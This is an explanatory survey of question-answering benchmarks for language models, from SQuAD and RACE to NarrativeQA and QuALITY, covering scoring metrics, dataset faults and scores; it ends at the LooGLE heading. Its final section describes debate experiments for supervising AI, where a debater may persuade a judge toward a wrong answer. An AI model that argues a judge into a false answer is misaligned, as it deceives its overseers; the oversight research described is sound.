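# How question-answering benchmarks for language models grew from short passages to 200,000-token inputs

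## Short-passage reading tests and the terms needed to follow what came after

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of questions about texts that researchers use to measure how well a model understands those texts. Each item consists of a text, a question about it and a reference answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct. The model receives the text and the question and produces an answer. A scoring rule compares that answer with the reference answer, and the model's score is the average over all items.

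Reading tests in the 2010s used short texts, usually a paragraph or a news article. Six later benchmarks used texts of thousands and then hundreds of thousands of words: NarrativeQA (2017), QuALITY (2021), LooGLE (2023), and LV-Eval, NovelQA and Loong (all 2024). Much of their design was a reaction to faults that researchers had found in the short tests.

### Three tests of the 2010s

Researchers wanted enough reading questions to train models as well as test them, but people write questions slowly. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, instead made questions from the few summary bullet points that the CNN and Daily Mail websites published with each article. They deleted one name from a bullet point and had the model fill the gap. For example, an article about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson yielded "Producer X will not press charges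 against Jeremy Clarkson", where X was Oisin Tymon. The method produced well over a million questions on articles that averaged roughly 760 to 810 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

A reader can fill some gaps without the article, such as the X in "the hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced the names in every article with arbitrary codes such as "ent212" and reshuffled the codes each time a model saw the item, so that general knowledge would not help. The answer in CNN/Daily Mail is always one of these codes, and an article contains about 26 of them.

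Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) returned to human question writers for *SQuAD*, paying online workers to write 107,785 questions about single paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a span, a run of words copied from the paragraph. For example, a paragraph on weather has the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer "gravity". The paragraphs average about 150 tokens. People scored 86.8 on F1, a measure of word overlap explained below, and the researchers' own model scored 51.0. By the time the rival test *NewsQA* (2016) appeared later that year, the best published model had reached 77.8 on SQuAD.

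*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. The passages average 322 tokens. Each question has four options, whose wording need not occur in the passage, so teachers could ask about a text's main idea or its author's attitude, which often can't be answered by copying a span of the passage. The best models of the time answered 43% of the questions correctly, against a human ceiling of 95%.

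### One sentence was usually enough

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), Chen, Bolton and Manning analyzed 100 of the CNN questions by hand. Only two required information from more than one sentence of the article. In 54, the words around the gap either recurred in the article or paraphrased a single sentence of it, and in another 19 a partial clue, such as a shared word, was enough to find the answer. The remaining 25 were ambiguous, very hard, or affected by errors in the automatic coding of names. Their neural network answered 73.6% of the CNN questions correctly, which they believed was close to the highest achievable score.

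SQuAD looked little better. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, examined 50 of its questions and found that a single sentence from the passage was enough to answer 92% of the answerable ones. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, applied a cruder check to the whole development set and found that the sentence sharing the most words with the question contained the answer in 76.3% of cases. One of their examples asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. A model can answer it knowing only that "when" calls for a date, because the passage has just one, November 2014.

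These figures overstate the case a little. A SQuAD paragraph has about five sentences, so a random guess finds the right one about a fifth of the time, and a model can find the right sentence but still fail to answer the question. The model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built located the right sentence in 79.3% of cases but matched a reference answer exactly in only 40%. A model also may not have used a shortcut just because the question permitted one.

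Two papers give better evidence on that last point. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, inserted distracting sentences into SQuAD paragraphs without changing the right answer or misleading human readers. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. Models that had followed the meaning of the paragraph should have lost far less. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) described a competitive system whose main advantage over a plain neural network was that it tracked which words in the passage also occurred in the question.

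Lai and colleagues found that plain word matching could answer 15.8% of the questions in RACE, compared with 39.8% in SQuAD. They also found that 25.8% of RACE questions required the reader to combine several sentences, compared with 11.9% in SQuAD and 2% in CNN. But a RACE passage is about 240 words long, so those sentences are never far apart.

In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) suspected that the fault lay in how people wrote the questions, because a writer who can see the passage tends to pick a sentence and ask about it. The questions in their own benchmark were about whole books and film scripts instead of short passages.

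### Terms for longer inputs

Longer texts bring problems that don't arise with a single paragraph, and these problems have their own terms. Suppose that Marlow Pumps, an invented manufacturer, has published annual reports for 2021, 2022 and 2023, each 30,000 words long.

Models read text in tokens, and in English a token is about three quarters of a word. The articles in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) are 2,000 to 8,000 tokens long, or 1,500 to 6,000 words. At the same ratio, each Marlow report is about 40,000 tokens and the set about 120,000. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024), windows grew from 2,000 tokens to 32,000, and in some models to 128,000 or 200,000.

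A model with a window of 100,000 tokens can't take in all three reports. One remedy is truncation, in which the tester cuts off what does not fit. Cutting 20,000 tokens from the end removes the second half of the 2023 report, so the model can only guess at anything in that half. The other remedy is retrieval, in which a search program looks for passages related to the question. Giving the model only those passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Pang and colleagues did something similar for models whose windows were much shorter than the articles in their test.

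The evidence for a question consists of the passages a reader needs to answer it. Most question types in long-text benchmarks differ in where the evidence lies.

| Type | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop question: one place in the text is enough | What was Marlow's revenue in 2022? | One line of the 2022 report (£46 million) |
| Multi-hop question: the reader must combine two or more separate pieces of evidence | Who manages the factory that opened in 2022? | A page on the opening of the Leeds factory, and a staff list elsewhere in the same report with Ruth Adeyemi as manager at Leeds |
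| Multi-document question: the evidence lies in several documents supplied together | In which of the three years was revenue highest? | The revenue line in each report (£40 million, £46 million, £44 million) |
| Summarisation task: the reader gives an overview of the whole text | How did the business change from 2021 to 2023? | All three reports |

The types overlap. The question about the best year is both multi-hop and multi-document, since answering it requires comparing three figures. A summarisation task is easy to confuse with a question written from a summary. If a question writer reads a two-page digest of the 2022 report and asks who manages the Leeds factory, the result is still an ordinary question about a detail.

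Retrieval works much better for some of these types than for others. A search for "revenue 2022" will probably find the right line. A search using the words of the factory question finds the page about the opening but may miss the staff list, because the word that links the two, "Leeds", is not in the question. The summarisation task has nothing in particular to search for.

Testers can also lengthen an input without changing the question by adding a distractor document, meaning one that does not help to answer it. For example, they could add a rival pump maker's annual report, whose revenue figures might mislead a careless reader.

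The best-known test of long inputs, Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), involves very little reading. The tester hides one unrelated fact in a long text and asks the model for it, then repeats this with the fact at different depths and the text at different lengths. This amounts to a single-hop question with a lot of padding. Chroma, a company that makes search software, notes that the original fact and question share words, so even word matching helps to find the fact.

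### Scoring an answer

SQuAD's makers scored by word overlap. Their strictest measure, exact match, counts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, apart from punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer, and

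F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

Word order plays no part, and where a question has several reference answers the best match counts.

Suppose the question is why Marlow's revenue fell in 2023, and the reference answer is "a strike at the Leeds factory", which has four words without its articles. One model wrongly answers "a fire at the Leeds factory". Three of its four words match, so P and R are both 3/4 and F1 is 0.75. Another model correctly answers "workers in Leeds walked out". Only one of its five words matches, so P is 1/5, R is 1/4 and F1 is 0.22, less than a third of the wrong answer's score.

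ROUGE-L, which testers often use for longer answers, does account for word order. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes precision and recall from its length. ROUGE-L does not help here, because the two answers again get 0.75 and 0.22 when the articles are removed.

F1 scores real answers just as badly. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD in which the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The answer "P is not equal to NP", a different mathematical claim, scores 0.84. Where the reference was "no", the correct answer "He never graduated from the university" scored zero. Such cases are not rare. Min and colleagues checked 50 answers that exact match had marked as errors and found that 29 were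 correct but worded differently. *'Tis but Thy Name* (2022) reports that F1 doesn't track correctness well at any pass mark. Yuan and colleagues later changed F1 for LV-Eval so that it first checks for the answer's keywords.

Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording because the model only picks an option. The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right. Pang and colleagues chose this format for QuALITY because they doubted that ROUGE and similar measures could assess free answers fairly. The drawback is that guessing among four options already scores 25% on average, and the options can contain clues to the answer. Sugawara and colleagues gave a model of that period the RACE passages and options but only the first word of each question. It scored 36.4%, against 42.7% with the full question, so most of its accuracy above chance did not depend on seeing the rest of the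 question.

The newest marking method is the model judge, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and marks the last correct or incorrect. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with human markers on 1,288 answers to questions from four short-passage tests. Exact match correlated with the human marks at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85. It marked numerical answers well but was less reliable on answers such as job titles. Earlier studies had found that judges can favour their own output, but Ho and colleagues saw no sign of that, perhaps because checking a short answer against a reference leaves little room for personal preference.

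*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists of facts, later reported similar results. The judge's grades matched the human graders' on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, and its overall scores were slightly lower than theirs.

The choice of judge still matters a lot. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human markers, and 27 reached its top tier of agreement. On the answers that Ho and colleagues collected, the small model Mistral 7B had a correlation of only 0.65, compared with 0.85 for Qwen. Two papers that use different judges may therefore report different scores for identical answers, a problem that F1 and multiple choice do not have.

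## NarrativeQA: questions about whole books and film scripts

Kočiský and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford had people write the questions for NarrativeQA from plot summaries about a page long, without seeing the full text. Models then had to answer from the whole book or film script. The team chose fiction because a story explains most of what its reader needs to know. Someone who has never met the word "muggle" can learn it from the Harry Potter books.

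### Writing questions from a summary

The books came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and the scripts came from websites that collect them. Kočiský and colleagues matched the texts to Wikipedia plot summaries by title. Some matches could be wrong, because many books have film adaptations and films in a series often have similar names, so paid workers checked that each summary and text belonged to the same work. About 1,570 stories remained, half of them books and half scripts.

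Next, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, read the summaries and wrote ten questions each, with answers. They were told to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary. They had to use their own words, and the web page stopped them from copying text. They were also told not to write yes/no questions or questions about the author or the actors. This produced about 30 questions per story.

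A second worker then received each question and the summary, judged whether the summary answered the question, and if so wrote another reference answer. These workers rejected only 2.3% of the questions. Most answers are short, and the average is just under five tokens.

This method makes word matching less effective because a summary and a story describe the same events in different words. In Wikipedia's summary of *Ghostbusters II*, Dana Barrett has a son, Oscar, and a worker used this to write the question "How is Oscar related to Dana?" In the script, a man makes faces at a baby called Oscar and tells Dana, "That's a good-looking kid you got there, Ms. Barrett." The word "son" doesn't occur in the exchange, so the model has to infer the relationship.

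A summary can also bring together events that are far apart in the story. One question about the film *Jacob's Ladder* asks which injury kills Jacob. An attacker stabs him in the stomach with a bayonet early in the script, but a doctor doesn't pronounce him dead until the end. A model needs both scenes to be sure of the answer.

It is harder to say how often the method succeeded. About 44% of the reference answers occur word for word in the summary and 30% in the story, so most can't be copied exactly from the story. Kočiský and colleagues also examined questions on three films by hand and found that few merely paraphrased a sentence of the script, while most required reading at least several paragraphs. But three films are a small sample, and NarrativeQA does not record where the evidence for each question lies, so nobody can simply count its multi-hop questions. The QuALITY paper later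 objected to questions written from summaries, and its own question writers read the whole text.

### Size and question types

NarrativeQA has 46,765 questions, including 10,557 in the test set. The stories average about 60,000 tokens and the summaries about 650, so a model has to search roughly ninety times as much text as the question writer read. The longest story has 430,061 tokens.

*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) reports that the books in NarrativeQA's test set average 70,619 words, compared with 29,963 for the film scripts. A model that does well on the scripts may still do poorly on the books.

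Kočiský and colleagues sorted a sample of 300 questions by what they ask for. About 31% ask for a person, 25% for a description, 10% for a place, 9% for a reason and 8% for how something happened. Events, objects, numbers and a few other categories make up the rest.

These categories describe the answer but give little indication of what a reader must understand to find it. In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2021) had five people sort 1,000 questions by what the reader must understand. About three quarters of the questions concern events. About 34% ask about one part of an event, such as where someone was found, and 41% depend on how an event relates to something else, usually another event. For example, "Why is Barabas angry at the Maltese governor?" has the answer "He robbed him", which is another event. Only 23% ask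 about the attributes of people and things or the relations between them, the main subject of most other question-answering tests.

### The same questions with a summary or a full story

NarrativeQA has two tasks that use the same questions. In one, the model receives a summary of the story, and in the other, it receives only the full story. The summary task resembles the short-passage tests of the time, and the question writers worked from the same summary the model receives. In the full-story task, the questions are less likely to repeat the wording of the text, because the writers worked from the summary.

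No neural model of 2017 could process a whole book, so Kočiský and colleagues cut each story into 200-word chunks, ranked the chunks by how similar their vocabulary was to the question's, and passed the best ones to the model in story order. They tested two kinds of model on these chunks. A span-prediction model copied one run of words from the text, as models did on SQuAD. The Attention Sum Reader, which had done well on CNN/Daily Mail, built its answer by picking one word at a time from the text. A third model received only the question.

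The table gives their test results in ROUGE-L, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Summary | Full story |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who had the summary | 57.0 | not tested |
| Span prediction | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 22.3 | 14.0 (with 20 chunks) |
| Model given only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Closest span, chosen by a program that knows the answer | 59.9 | 49.9 |

Span prediction lost five sixths of its score on the full stories. The Attention Sum Reader's score fell less, but with 20 retrieved chunks it was less than one point above that of the model given no text. The team also tested an easier version in which the model had to pick the right answer from all the answers to questions about the same story. On that version, the Attention Sum Reader with 20 chunks did slightly worse than the model without text.

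The last row of the table helps explain the collapse. A program that knew the reference answer could usually find a similar run of words somewhere in the story, so the main difficulty was finding the right place without knowing the answer. Some of those matches are accidental, however, such as when the answer is the name of a main character, which appears on almost every page of the book.

Kočiský and colleagues calculated the human score of 57.0 by comparing answers from two workers who both had the summary. The score therefore measures how similarly two people word an answer, and correct answers in different words lower it. Nobody in the study read a book and then answered questions about it, so NarrativeQA has no human score for its full-story task.

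By 2021 models had passed that figure on the summaries. BART, a language model that writes its own answers, scored 66.9 after training by Mou and colleagues. The comparison favors the model because its answers could match either of two reference answers, while the human answers had only one to match. On the full stories, their best system scored 29.2, compared with 16.8 for BART given no story text. Judged by ROUGE-L alone, improved models had nearly solved the summary task but had made much less progress on whole books.

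Mou and colleagues traced much of the remaining difficulty to retrieval. The passages of one book share characters and settings, so they resemble each other more than separate Wikipedia articles do. The top ten passages from their best search program contained a reference answer word for word in only 27% of cases. When they let a search program use the correct answer as well as the question, the ROUGE-L score rose from 29.2 to 39.3, still far below the summary result. Questions about causes were the hardest, with a score of 22.9, compared with 40.5 for questions about how people or things are related.

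### Why many scores come from the summaries

A single book can exceed a model's context window and costs about a hundred times as much to process as a summary, which fits into almost any window. Many researchers therefore used only the summary task. *Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension* (2019) is an early example.

The best-known case is HELM, a broad comparison of language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduces NarrativeQA as a test of understanding books and film scripts, chosen to represent stories among HELM's question-answering tests. But HELM gave models only the summaries, sampled one question per story to save money, and scored the answers by F1. Because the summaries are short, a HELM score on NarrativeQA doesn't measure how well a model handles long inputs. The questions were written from summaries to keep models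 that read the full text from finding answers by matching words, and giving models the summaries removes that protection.

Even researchers who use the full texts often reduce the task. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) kept only stories of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens and sampled 40 of them. Anyone comparing two NarrativeQA scores has to check which text the models received and how much of it.

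### LiteraryQA's corrections

A low score on the full stories could reflect poor reading by the models or faults in the benchmark. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) examined NarrativeQA's test set and found many problems.

Eight of the 177 books came with the summary of a different work, so a model could not answer their questions from the text. Many files contained web-page code or Project Gutenberg's licence terms. Some questions misstated the plot. One asked why "a new ship" was brought in from Liverpool, but in the summary a new crew arrives. Some reference answers were wrong or misspelled. One question asked how Zuleika, the heroine of a novel set in Oxford, leaves the city, and its second reference answer was "All of the undergraduate students."

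Bonomo and colleagues first removed the mismatched books. To get a uniform set of prose fiction, they also removed the film scripts, 20 plays and 11 books that were not narratives. This reduced the test set from 355 stories to 138. They then cut the extra material, about 3,000 tokens per book, and deleted duplicate questions.

For the remaining questions, they used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each question and answer with the summary and rewrite those it flagged as faulty. Two of the researchers checked its corrections on 20 books. About 95% were right when Haiku had changed just the question or just the answers, but only 65% were right when it had changed both, so the team discarded all 308 items with both changed. The final set has 3,785 questions.

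Haiku altered 38% of the questions or their answers, but the share of faulty items is probably lower, because Haiku also rephrased many that the human checkers considered acceptable. Some faulty items may also remain, because Haiku worked from the Wikipedia summaries rather than the books and would have missed any mistakes in those summaries.

Scoring was also a problem because overlap metrics penalized correct paraphrases, as they had on SQuAD. A model that wrote "Bêlit" for a character's name got a ROUGE-L of zero because the references spelled it "Belit", without the accent.

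To find out how much this matters, Bonomo and colleagues had seven models answer 500 questions from NarrativeQA and 500 from LiteraryQA, and marked all 7,000 answers by hand from 1 to 5. They then used Kendall's tau to compare how each automatic measure ranked the seven models with how the human marks ranked them. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The model judges marked the answers once with only the reference answers and once with the book's summary as well.

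| Measure | NarrativeQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms and related word forms | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Model judge Prometheus 2 7B | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| The same judge with the summary | 0.32 | 0.69 |

ROUGE-L and F1 were almost useless for ranking these models. Bonomo and colleagues took the higher values on LiteraryQA as a sign that their corrections had worked. The evidence for that is weaker, because a ranking of seven models has wide margins of error and because agreement for another judge, GPT-4.1, fell slightly from 0.35 to 0.33 when it had only the reference answers.

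The early ROUGE-L results still have some value despite this problem. Bonomo and colleagues mention a 2019 study that found moderately good agreement between overlap scores and human marks for older systems, whose answers resembled the references because they copied words from the text. Differences in wording cannot easily explain a fall from 36.3 to 6.2 in one such system. But a difference of a few points between two current models means very little, because they phrase their answers freely.

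### Recent scores

The LiteraryQA results show how far the measures can disagree. In the table below, the judge is Prometheus 2, which gives marks from 1 to 5.

| Model | ROUGE-L, whole book | Judge, whole book | Judge, summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.3 | 3.30 | not reported |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.7 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.0 | 3.12 | 4.11 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.0 | 2.98 | 4.17 |
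| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 23.0 | 2.86 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 2.84 | 3.98 |
| NExtLong-8B | 41.6 | 2.84 | 4.09 |

NExtLong-8B has the highest ROUGE-L score but the judge's lowest rating, while Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks first with the judge and second to last on ROUGE-L. Haiku's results need some caution because the model also corrected the questions and answers. Its ROUGE-L on these 138 books rose from 21.7 to 25.3 after the corrections, while Gemini's barely changed. Some of that gain may come from reference answers that Haiku worded itself.

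All five models that Bonomo and colleagues tested with both the summary and the book scored about one mark higher with the summary. The gap that Kočiský and colleagues found in 2017 therefore remained in 2025, even though most of these models could take in a whole book at once. Given only the title, the five models scored between 1.6 and 1.9, so memory explains only part of their results.

Newer models do better. Ou and Lapata (2026), in *Storyline Trees*, tested Qwen3-235B on 105 of the books, which average 115,083 tokens by that model's count. When the model read each book directly, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 60.2% of its answers. The score rose to 69.2% when the model could use an outline of the plot to choose which scenes to fetch. A rival method, in which several copies of the model each read part of the book and exchanged findings, reached 68.1%. With 2,872 questions, that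 gap is too small to show which method is better. This version of Qwen3-235B dates from July 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, so 69% should not be taken as the limit for current models on these books.

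## QuALITY: questions that a quick search should not answer

Pang and colleagues wanted the people who wrote and approved QuALITY's questions to read the text itself instead of a summary, so they chose much shorter texts than NarrativeQA's. QuALITY's articles average 5,159 tokens, about a twelfth the length of a NarrativeQA story. A person can read one and answer twenty questions on it in about an hour.

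QuALITY also argues that NarrativeQA's books and films are often famous, so a model may have learned their plots from discussions in its training data. Each QuALITY question has four options, to avoid the difficulty of marking free-text answers.

### How people wrote and tested the questions

Of QuALITY's 381 articles, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction and mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. Another 66 are from the magazine *Slate*, and the remaining 30 are other nonfiction. The team limited texts to 6,000 words and shortened about 40% of the Gutenberg texts to fit, so some questions concern only part of a longer story.

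The team hired 22 freelance writers, half of whom had taught English or literature at a high school or college. Two writers read each article, and each wrote ten questions about it. Writers earned $12.50 per article, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question that careful readers found clear and answered correctly but most hurried readers got wrong. About four questions in ten earned the bonus.

The hurried readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and five of them tried each question. Each worker read the question and its options before seeing the article, then had 40 seconds to skim the article or search it for keywords. Once it disappeared, they had five more seconds to choose an answer. If most of the five failed, the question counted as "hard". Pang and colleagues reasoned that if a person can find the answer by skimming or searching for keywords, a model can probably find it without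 understanding the rest of the text.

This test works only if the workers try, so every set of ten included one easy question that a single keyword search would answer, such as who spoke a certain line. Workers got 83.8% of these right, compared with 48.2% of the real questions. They also improved with practice, from 39.5% on the real questions in the first round to 58.4% in the last. The "hard" label therefore isn't quite uniform, because the workers who tested later questions were better at searching.

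Readers with no time limit then read each whole article, answered its questions and judged whether each question was clear. Three people answered each training question, and five answered each question in the development and test sets. The team kept a question if more than half of the answers agreed on one option and most readers considered it clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed, and 49.9% of those were hard. The share of hard questions was higher for stories (54.7%) than for *Slate* articles (40.0%) or the other nonfiction (26.2%).

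This procedure cost $9.10 per question, including spending on questions the team later discarded. The whole benchmark cost roughly $61,000. The procedure would cost far more with NarrativeQA's books, since several people would have to read each one.

The questions require more interpretation than those in the short-passage tests. Pang and colleagues sorted 500 of them by hand, allowing more than one type per question. About 33% ask which description of a person or situation is right, 31% ask for a reason, and 28% require an interpretation that goes beyond what the text states. For example, "How do you think Meredith feels about the rest of the crew?" requires the reader to infer a character's feelings. Some questions ask only for simple facts, such as how many caves two characters had traveled through before their crash.

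### Scores from 2021 to 2026

Most of the models that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 could process only 512 tokens at once. For these models, a search program scored every sentence in the article against the question and passed on the highest-scoring ones, up to 300 words in total. The best model, DeBERTaV3-large, was trained on RACE and then on QuALITY. It answered 55.4% of all questions correctly and, with a different search method, 46.7% of the hard ones.

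People scored 93.5% on all questions and 89.1% on the hard ones. These scores are based on the majority vote of three new readers on 367 questions, so one person reading alone would probably score a little lower.

The 2021 models made poor use of the articles. DeBERTaV3-large scored 43.3% when it saw only the question and the options, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Adding selected sentences from the article raised its score by just 12 points. Longformer, which could take in 4,096 tokens and therefore most of a typical article, scored 39.5%, lower than DeBERTaV3-large scored without the article.

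Scores rose quickly once larger language models arrived. The table combines results from the official leaderboard of Pang and colleagues, *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*, and *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). RAPTOR is a retrieval method that searches summaries as well as original passages.

| Year | Model | What it read | All questions (%) | Hard questions (%) |
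|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large | Up to 300 words of selected sentences | 55.4 | 46.7 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with RAPTOR | Retrieved text | 82.6 | 76.2 |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Whole article | 74.7 | 64.3 |
| 2024 | PaLM 2-L | Whole article | 85.8 | not reported |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with RAPTOR | Retrieved text | 83.1 | 77.3 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole article | 97.2 | not reported |
| 2021 | People | Whole article | 93.5 | 89.1 |

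The rows do not all use the same questions. The leaderboard uses the 2,128 test questions, whose answers Pang and colleagues have kept private. PaLM 2-L answered the 2,086 development questions, and Gemini answered a sample of 214. These differences are too small to explain a rise from 55% to 97%.

The leaderboard was last updated in September 2024, when the best system was still ten points below the human score of 93.5%. In tests that Zhu and colleagues ran in 2026, all three models beat that score. A GPT model and a DeepSeek model each scored 94.4%, and the third model scored 97.2%. The gap between 94.4% and 97.2% is only six of the 214 questions, too few to rank the models. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions rather than poor reading.

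*PEEK* (2026) needed a test with many questions about one long text, and rejected QuALITY as too short and too easy, since even small models scored above 70%. QuALITY can still reveal a weak model or a poor retrieval method, but it no longer distinguishes the best models from each other or from people.

### How much of the article a question needs

Pang and colleagues' data give only limited support for their conclusion that QuALITY's questions "require reasoning over the full passage". The untimed readers rated how much of the article they needed for each question. On hard questions, they chose a third of the article or more in only 26.1% of ratings, a long paragraph or two in another 55%, and just a sentence or two in about 19%.

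The easy questions were similar, with 21.7% of ratings at a third or more. If the timed test mainly selected questions about the whole text, this gap should be much larger. A hurried reader can also get a question wrong because the relevant paragraph shares no keywords with it, or because the options are hard to tell apart. Even without the article, DeBERTaV3-large scored lower on the hard questions (38.2%) than on the full set (43.3%), so part of the hard questions' difficulty does not come from finding the evidence.

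These ratings are a weak measure, however, because readers often disagreed about how much text a question needed. Their median agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

As further evidence, Pang and colleagues let the search program use the correct answer as its search query. The best model given these excerpts scored 78.3% on the development set, about 15 points below the human score. They took this to mean that finding the right excerpts isn't enough. But the model, RoBERTa-base, was weak by later standards and may have misread good excerpts. Its score may also be too high, because training on QuALITY excerpts selected with the correct answer may have taught it to choose whichever option most resembled the excerpt. When trained on RACE alone, it scored only 53.4% on excerpts chosen in the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't show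 how much text the questions need.

An, Gong and colleagues (2023), however, found that a reader could answer most of the QuALITY questions they checked from extracted paragraphs. They were correcting or deleting faulty questions for *L-Eval*, one of several collections of long-text tests from 2023, which includes 202 questions based on QuALITY. They therefore added some that depend on the entire text, such as "How many words are there in the story?" and "The longest dialogue is spoken by whom?" These questions test counting and comparing lengths more than understanding. An and colleagues noted that people would rarely ask such questions, and added very few.

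Their scores don't show that a few paragraphs are enough to answer the questions. GPT-3.5 answered 61.4% of the questions correctly with the full story and 59.4% with passages from a keyword-based search program. But the program could supply up to four passages of 1,000 tokens each, which is more than half of an average story in L-Eval.

The tests of PaLM 2-L on the development questions are more informative because they varied the amount of text the model was given. The model first divided each article into "pages" of up to 600 words at natural breaks. It then answered from the whole article, from the pages that a search program ranked highest, or from its own shortened version of every page. The results with two search programs were as follows.

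| What PaLM 2-L read | Approximate share of the article's length | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One retrieved page | 10% | 70.3 to 71.3 |
| Two retrieved pages | 20% | 79.0 to 79.1 |
| Four retrieved pages | 40% | 84.4 to 84.9 |
| Shortened version of every page | 15% | 77.5 |
| Whole article | 100% | 85.8 |

One page was enough for most questions, although some of the correct answers must have been guesses. Using four pages instead of one added about 14 points and worked almost as well as using the whole article. A substantial minority of questions therefore seem to need evidence from more than one place, or at least more chances for the search program to find the right page.

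The shortened version covered the entire article in about 650 words but left out most details. With it alone, the model scored only slightly lower than with two original pages, so an overview of the story evidently helps with many questions, even though few need every part of it. The model scored highest when it had the shortened version and could reopen up to six original pages one at a time, reaching 87.2%, slightly more than with the whole article.

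The choice of retrieval method still matters with newer models. In *Narrative Knowledge Weaver*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 material from six retrieval systems and asked it 2,523 QuALITY questions. Its accuracy ranged from 64.2% with an ordinary search program to 86.2% with their own system, which records a story's characters, events and plot lines. A simpler system that indexes people, things and their relations reached 85.5%, so the detailed record of the plot added little. But on full film scripts, their system beat the simpler one by 22 points, so they described QuALITY as "more passage-centered" than the film-script test.

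Even 86.2% is well below the 94% to 97% that other recent models scored with whole articles. The models and questions differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but good retrieval probably still misses something that reading the whole article provides. Together, these results suggest that most QuALITY questions test careful reading of a few hard-to-find passages, and only a minority test understanding of the whole text.

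### Debates about an article the judge cannot see

Researchers also use QuALITY to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge, either a person or a model, chooses between them without a reference answer. Testing debate requires questions that have a known correct answer but that the judge can't easily answer alone. QuALITY's questions meet this requirement if researchers hide the article from the judge.

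*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a typical setup. Both debaters read the article, and each receives one of two possible answers to defend. The judge sees only the transcript of their arguments and picks an answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters also swap sides and the researchers average the results. If judges choose the correct answer more often after a debate than without one, the arguments helped them make up for not having read the article.

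In 2022 Alicia Parrish, one of QuALITY's makers, and her colleagues found that a single turn of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. The best-known positive result came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used debates with several rounds and found that judges picked the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The result could have gone the other way, because the debater with the wrong answer also becomes more persuasive. A likely explanation is that the correct answer is easier to defend when both sides can use the article as evidence.

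Hiding the article puts a judge at only one kind of disadvantage. A judge who could read it might settle the question in minutes, but a person supervising a more capable AI might not understand the evidence even with full access to it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore relied on a difference in ability between debaters and judges, and gave the debaters no private information. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued before human judges who were not experts in the subject and before various AI judges, including small models such as Llama 3.1 8B. The human judges corrected their mistakes through debate, but the weaker models did not. A positive result with human judges may therefore not hold in cheaper experiments that replace them with weak models.

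## LooGLE: separating questions with nearby and widely spread evidence

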